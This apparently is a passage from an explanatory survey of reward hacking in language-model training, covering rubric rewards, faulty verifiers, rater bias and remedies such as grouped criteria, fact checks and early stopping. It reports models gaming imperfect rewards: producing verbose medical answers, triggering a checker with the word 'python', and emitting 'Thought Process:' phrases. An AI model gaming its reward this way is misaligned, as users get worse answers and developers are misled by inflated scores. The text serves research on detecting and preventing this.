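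*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the stronger claim that any optimized AI system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. In the paper's model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among qualities, giving weight λ to the reward and the remaining weight to the developer's real aims. Suppose λ is 0.8, the developer values correctness and user satisfaction equally, and the reward measures only satisfaction. The system then acts as if satisfaction were worth 1 and correctness 0.2. If quality grows with the square root of effort, correctness gets 4% of the effort instead of half.

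Wang and Huang's proof compares the trained system with an ideal division of effort, not with the same system before training, so it doesn't imply that training makes a model less correct. InstructGPT became more truthful after training. The qualities also compete in the proof because the budget of effort is fixed. They accept that effort on one quality can improve a related one, which reduces this effect. They say some neglect will remain unless the match is perfect, but they don't prove it.

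### What a developer can change

Besides lowering a weight, a developer can try to improve the evidence. Most of the options change one part of the rating formula.

| Remedy | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Score qualities separately | Allow a different discount for each |
| Check correctness automatically | Raise a and lower b |
| Score against an expert's list of criteria | Raise a and lower b |
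| Send hard items to experts | Raise a and lower b |
| Give careless raters less weight | Reduce the noise |
| Correct for length and style | Lower b |
| Limit optimization | Reduce the damage from whatever bias remains |

### Separate scores, and how to add them up

When raters give a response only an overall score, a developer has to discount the whole score. Separate scores for clarity and correctness let the developer trust the clarity ratings and discount the correctness ratings. This assumes that raters can judge the two qualities independently. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness were so similar that asking for both added little.

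The developer then has to combine the scores, and in a plain sum one quality can make up for another. If a reply earns a point each for being correct, clear, friendly, relevant and brief, the grapefruit reply gets four out of five, the same as a correct reply that is curt. The developer could instead count the other points only when the reply passes on correctness. The grapefruit reply would then score zero, but only if the judge of correctness noticed the error. Because failing on correctness cancels every other point, this rule suits a reliable check and is dangerous with a rating that should get a discount of 0.14.

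*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that adding up criteria into one reward can work badly. The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. An LLM judge checked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met. The study then measured coverage, the score on question-specific criteria of this kind, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training.

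| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The problem was visible in the reward before any training. Naming one more relevant item raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

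Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Grouping the original criteria, unchanged, recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. The full method, in the table's last row, also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. Because this adds new requirements, the full method's gain doesn't come only from adding up the same criteria differently. The model was also still far less appropriate than before training, at least according to the LLM that scored both measures.

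### Checking correctness automatically

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) kept a reward model fitted to human preferences and added checks for qualities the reward model judged badly. To check facts, an LLM finds the claims on which two responses differ, writes queries about them, collects evidence from a search engine or its own memory, and scores both responses. To check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, the LLM writes a short program and runs it.

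They tested this on RM-Bench, which includes pairs of responses that differ in factual correctness. In the hard pairs, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The preference model alone picked the correct response in 76.7% of normal pairs but 34.6% of hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. With GPT-4o mini running the checks, accuracy rose to 86.0% on normal pairs and 60.2% on hard ones.

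The step-by-step procedure mattered more than the extra model. Replacing the fact check with a single score from the same LLM lowered average accuracy from 73.1% to 54.0%. Using a search engine instead of the LLM's memory lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material.

Peng and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train a 7-billion-parameter model on its own responses, ranked with or without the checks. For this experiment, an open model, Llama 3 8B, ran the fact check instead of GPT-4o mini.

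| Training data | TriviaQA (quiz questions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 39.5 |
| Ranked by the preference model | 51.6 | 44.4 |
| Ranked by the preference model and the checks | 55.3 | 48.5 |

The checks mainly prevented a loss on the quiz questions. On TruthfulQA, the preference model alone produced a gain, and the checks roughly doubled it.

The system gave the preference score and every check a weight of 1, however reliable each was, so it didn't use the statistical discount. It also used an LLM to choose the checks for each question. Choosing the right check every time would have raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 76.7%.

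### When the checker is wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed the characteristic mistakes of automatic checkers across 58 studies. Programs that compare an answer with a key often reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Code tests tend to accept faulty programs. LLM judges usually accept too much, and some approved a response consisting of a single colon.

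For a checker that gives a pass or a fail, the useful part of the reward is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

where the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. If it accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7, and correct responses earn on average 0.7 more than wrong ones. When the errors are random, theory predicts that the model will learn at a rate scaled by J. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

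Models can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. However, a different model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in programming, but its figures are less reassuring than its title. The model's best unit-test score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%. At 50% the checker's verdicts are random, so a model could reach 0.781 without learning anything from them. The checker with 5% error rates therefore added only about 0.11, and raising both rates to 30% removed about a fifth of that gain. Most of these scores come from single runs.

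Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In an arithmetic experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. In another study, an LLM judge gave too much credit for phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

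A rater who trusts confident writing makes this kind of error, because a model can learn to sound confident. So J, like the statistical discount, can make a rater look more useful for training than they are.

The error rates may also change as models improve. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Researchers haven't measured this decline directly during training, but it is a good reason to estimate the discount repeatedly.

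### Rubrics as rewards

Experts can also write rubrics instead of rating every response. A pharmacist is needed to decide what a reply about simvastatin must contain, but an ordinary rater or an LLM judge can check whether the reply contains it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong LLM judge grading the answers against rubrics. They compared the judge's decisions with those of three leading models. In the medical training with the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge newly credited at the start and 65% at the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

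The medical answers got worse overall even with the stronger judge. When the three leading models compared answers using the rubrics, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also scored each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
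| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that required verified truth or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but not every false statement it might make. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this pattern if completeness and correctness were substitutes.

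Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance the rubrics and train again, so they can't be sure that the imbalance caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to the weighted sum instead. Both explanations could be partly right, since grouping the criteria recovered only some of the loss.

Rubrics written by experts might do better. Both studies trained on RubricHub, a collection of software-generated rubrics. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, where the weighting is less lopsided, with 76.1% on criteria about presence and 22.5% on criteria about absence.

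Researchers have also tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores responses on a random subset of the criteria at each training step. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins. Random selection can't add a missing criterion, and revision helps only if something detects the new kind of error.

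### Where expert time is worth the money

Some responses need an expert to judge them directly. Suppose, again with invented values, that an expert's correctness ratings have a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, that experts and ordinary raters judge clarity equally well, and that one expert costs as much as ten ordinary raters. The rating formula then gives these shares for the same money.

| | Clarity | Correctness |
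|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary raters | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| One expert | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In this example, one expert's correctness rating is worth more than the ratings of any number of ordinary raters, whose combined value can't exceed 0.20. To rate clarity, the developer should hire the ten ordinary raters. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the related conclusion that an employer designing jobs should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another.

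The developer still has to decide which responses need an expert. Disagreement between ordinary raters is a poor way to find errors that nearly all of them accept, so it may be better to sort responses by subject, for instance by sending every response about medicines to a pharmacist. Responses that raters decline to judge could also go to experts.

Whatever rule the developer uses, experts should also check a random sample of the remaining responses. The developer can use this sample to find what the rule misses and to estimate how strongly ordinary ratings correlate with correctness.

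This remedy depends on experts' verdicts being close to correct. It works less well when experts have different standards, as the psychiatrists did, or work outside their specialty.

### Giving careless raters less weight

Chatbot companies can collect huge numbers of ratings from users, but some users click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify them without knowing the right answers. The company shows each user pairs of responses in which one comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. In the researchers' model, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's response is

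1/2 + η × (p − 1/2),

where p is the chance that a fully attentive person would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If attentive people pick the stronger model 74% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 55% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, and the company drops the least attentive users.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices between two responses. They dropped the least attentive fifth of users and trained a model on the remaining choices. Its win rate against the original model was one to six percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's choices. When both responses came from the same model, the method couldn't distinguish attentive users from inattentive ones and brought no gain.

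The simulation can't show whether the method would improve correctness. An existing reward model made the attentive users' choices, so any errors it made counted as good judgment. Careless users chose at random, so the test included no users who read closely and were still misled.

The method could misclassify real users. If the stronger model also writes more persuasively, someone who always falls for persuasive writing will look attentive, while a pharmacist who often rejects that model's confident mistakes will look careless and may be filtered out. This filtering reduces noise but does not change b.

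Giving raters some questions with known answers would measure accuracy more directly. Cai and Li point out that this doesn't suit ordinary users, because a company can't choose what they ask.

### Correcting for length and style

A developer who could measure persuasiveness and knew how much it raised ratings could subtract its effect. In the invented example, the five raters' share for correctness would rise from 0.14 to 0.31. Adding raters would then help too, because the only remaining error would be noise.

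Length and formatting are much easier to measure than persuasiveness, so a model that is no longer rewarded for length may still be rewarded for sounding certain. Hosking and colleagues found that sounding certain can hide errors.

The correction for persuasiveness can also be too large. Its effect is often estimated from how fast ratings rise with persuasiveness across many responses. If persuasive responses also tend to be correct, this estimate includes part of the effect of correctness. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two qualities, the estimate would be 0.84 instead of the true 0.6, and subtracting it would remove some of the information about correctness. An experiment that presents the same facts in different styles avoids this mistake.

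Length isn't always what makes answers less appropriate. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers became four times as long during training, but shortening them by 42% did not restore their appropriateness.

### Limiting optimization

A developer can also accept a flawed reward and train on it less. *RubricArmor* cites work by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing a learned reward model raised the score from a better reward model up to a point, then lowered it. *Rubric Dropout* found a similar rise and fall with rubric rewards when it tested models on material unlike their training data.

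A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model slows this process, but also slows useful learning. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a higher penalty restored appropriateness only once the model had stopped learning.

Stopping training early can keep more of the gain if the developer stops at the right time. The training reward is a poor signal for when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training with the weak judge, the reward rose until the end, but the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

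The researchers propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where rubric scores from the three leading models peaked.

But this signal shows only when a model has stopped improving on the rubric, and its answers can start getting worse in other ways before then. In the medical training with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, so a developer who relied on the signal would have kept training even though the final model was less factually correct than the original.

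### Does overall preference already cover correctness?

All these remedies take work, so a developer might prefer to collect overall preferences and let raters weigh correctness themselves. People care about truth, and in HelpSteer2 ratings of helpfulness closely followed ratings of correctness. Even a weak signal of correctness might become clear over a million comparisons.

An overall preference can reflect correctness only through what the rater believes about it. Collecting a million comparisons would remove nearly all the noise but would not reduce the bias that raters share.

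Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, studied what predicts people's preferences between long answers. They scored answers automatically on nine qualities and fitted a simple statistical model to a sample of about 5,000 comparisons. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality only 0.05. The model predicted about 68% of choices, nearly as many as GPT-4o did.

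These weights show that a model can predict preferences fairly well even when factuality has little effect on its predictions, and a reward model needs only to predict preferences. They don't prove that people are indifferent to facts. An automatic factuality score contains errors, which pull its weight towards zero, and the nine qualities overlap so much that relevance received a negative weight. About 70% of the comparisons also came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers weren't asked to check anything.

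The objection is stronger where raters can easily check the answer, as with a summary of a short text in front of them. Overall preference may be enough there, and a separate check would add its own errors. A developer can test whether overall preference is enough by collecting pairs in which the wrong response is better written and counting how often the reward model picks the correct one. Ordinary pairs are too easy for this test, as the gap in accuracy between RM-Bench's normal and hard pairs shows.
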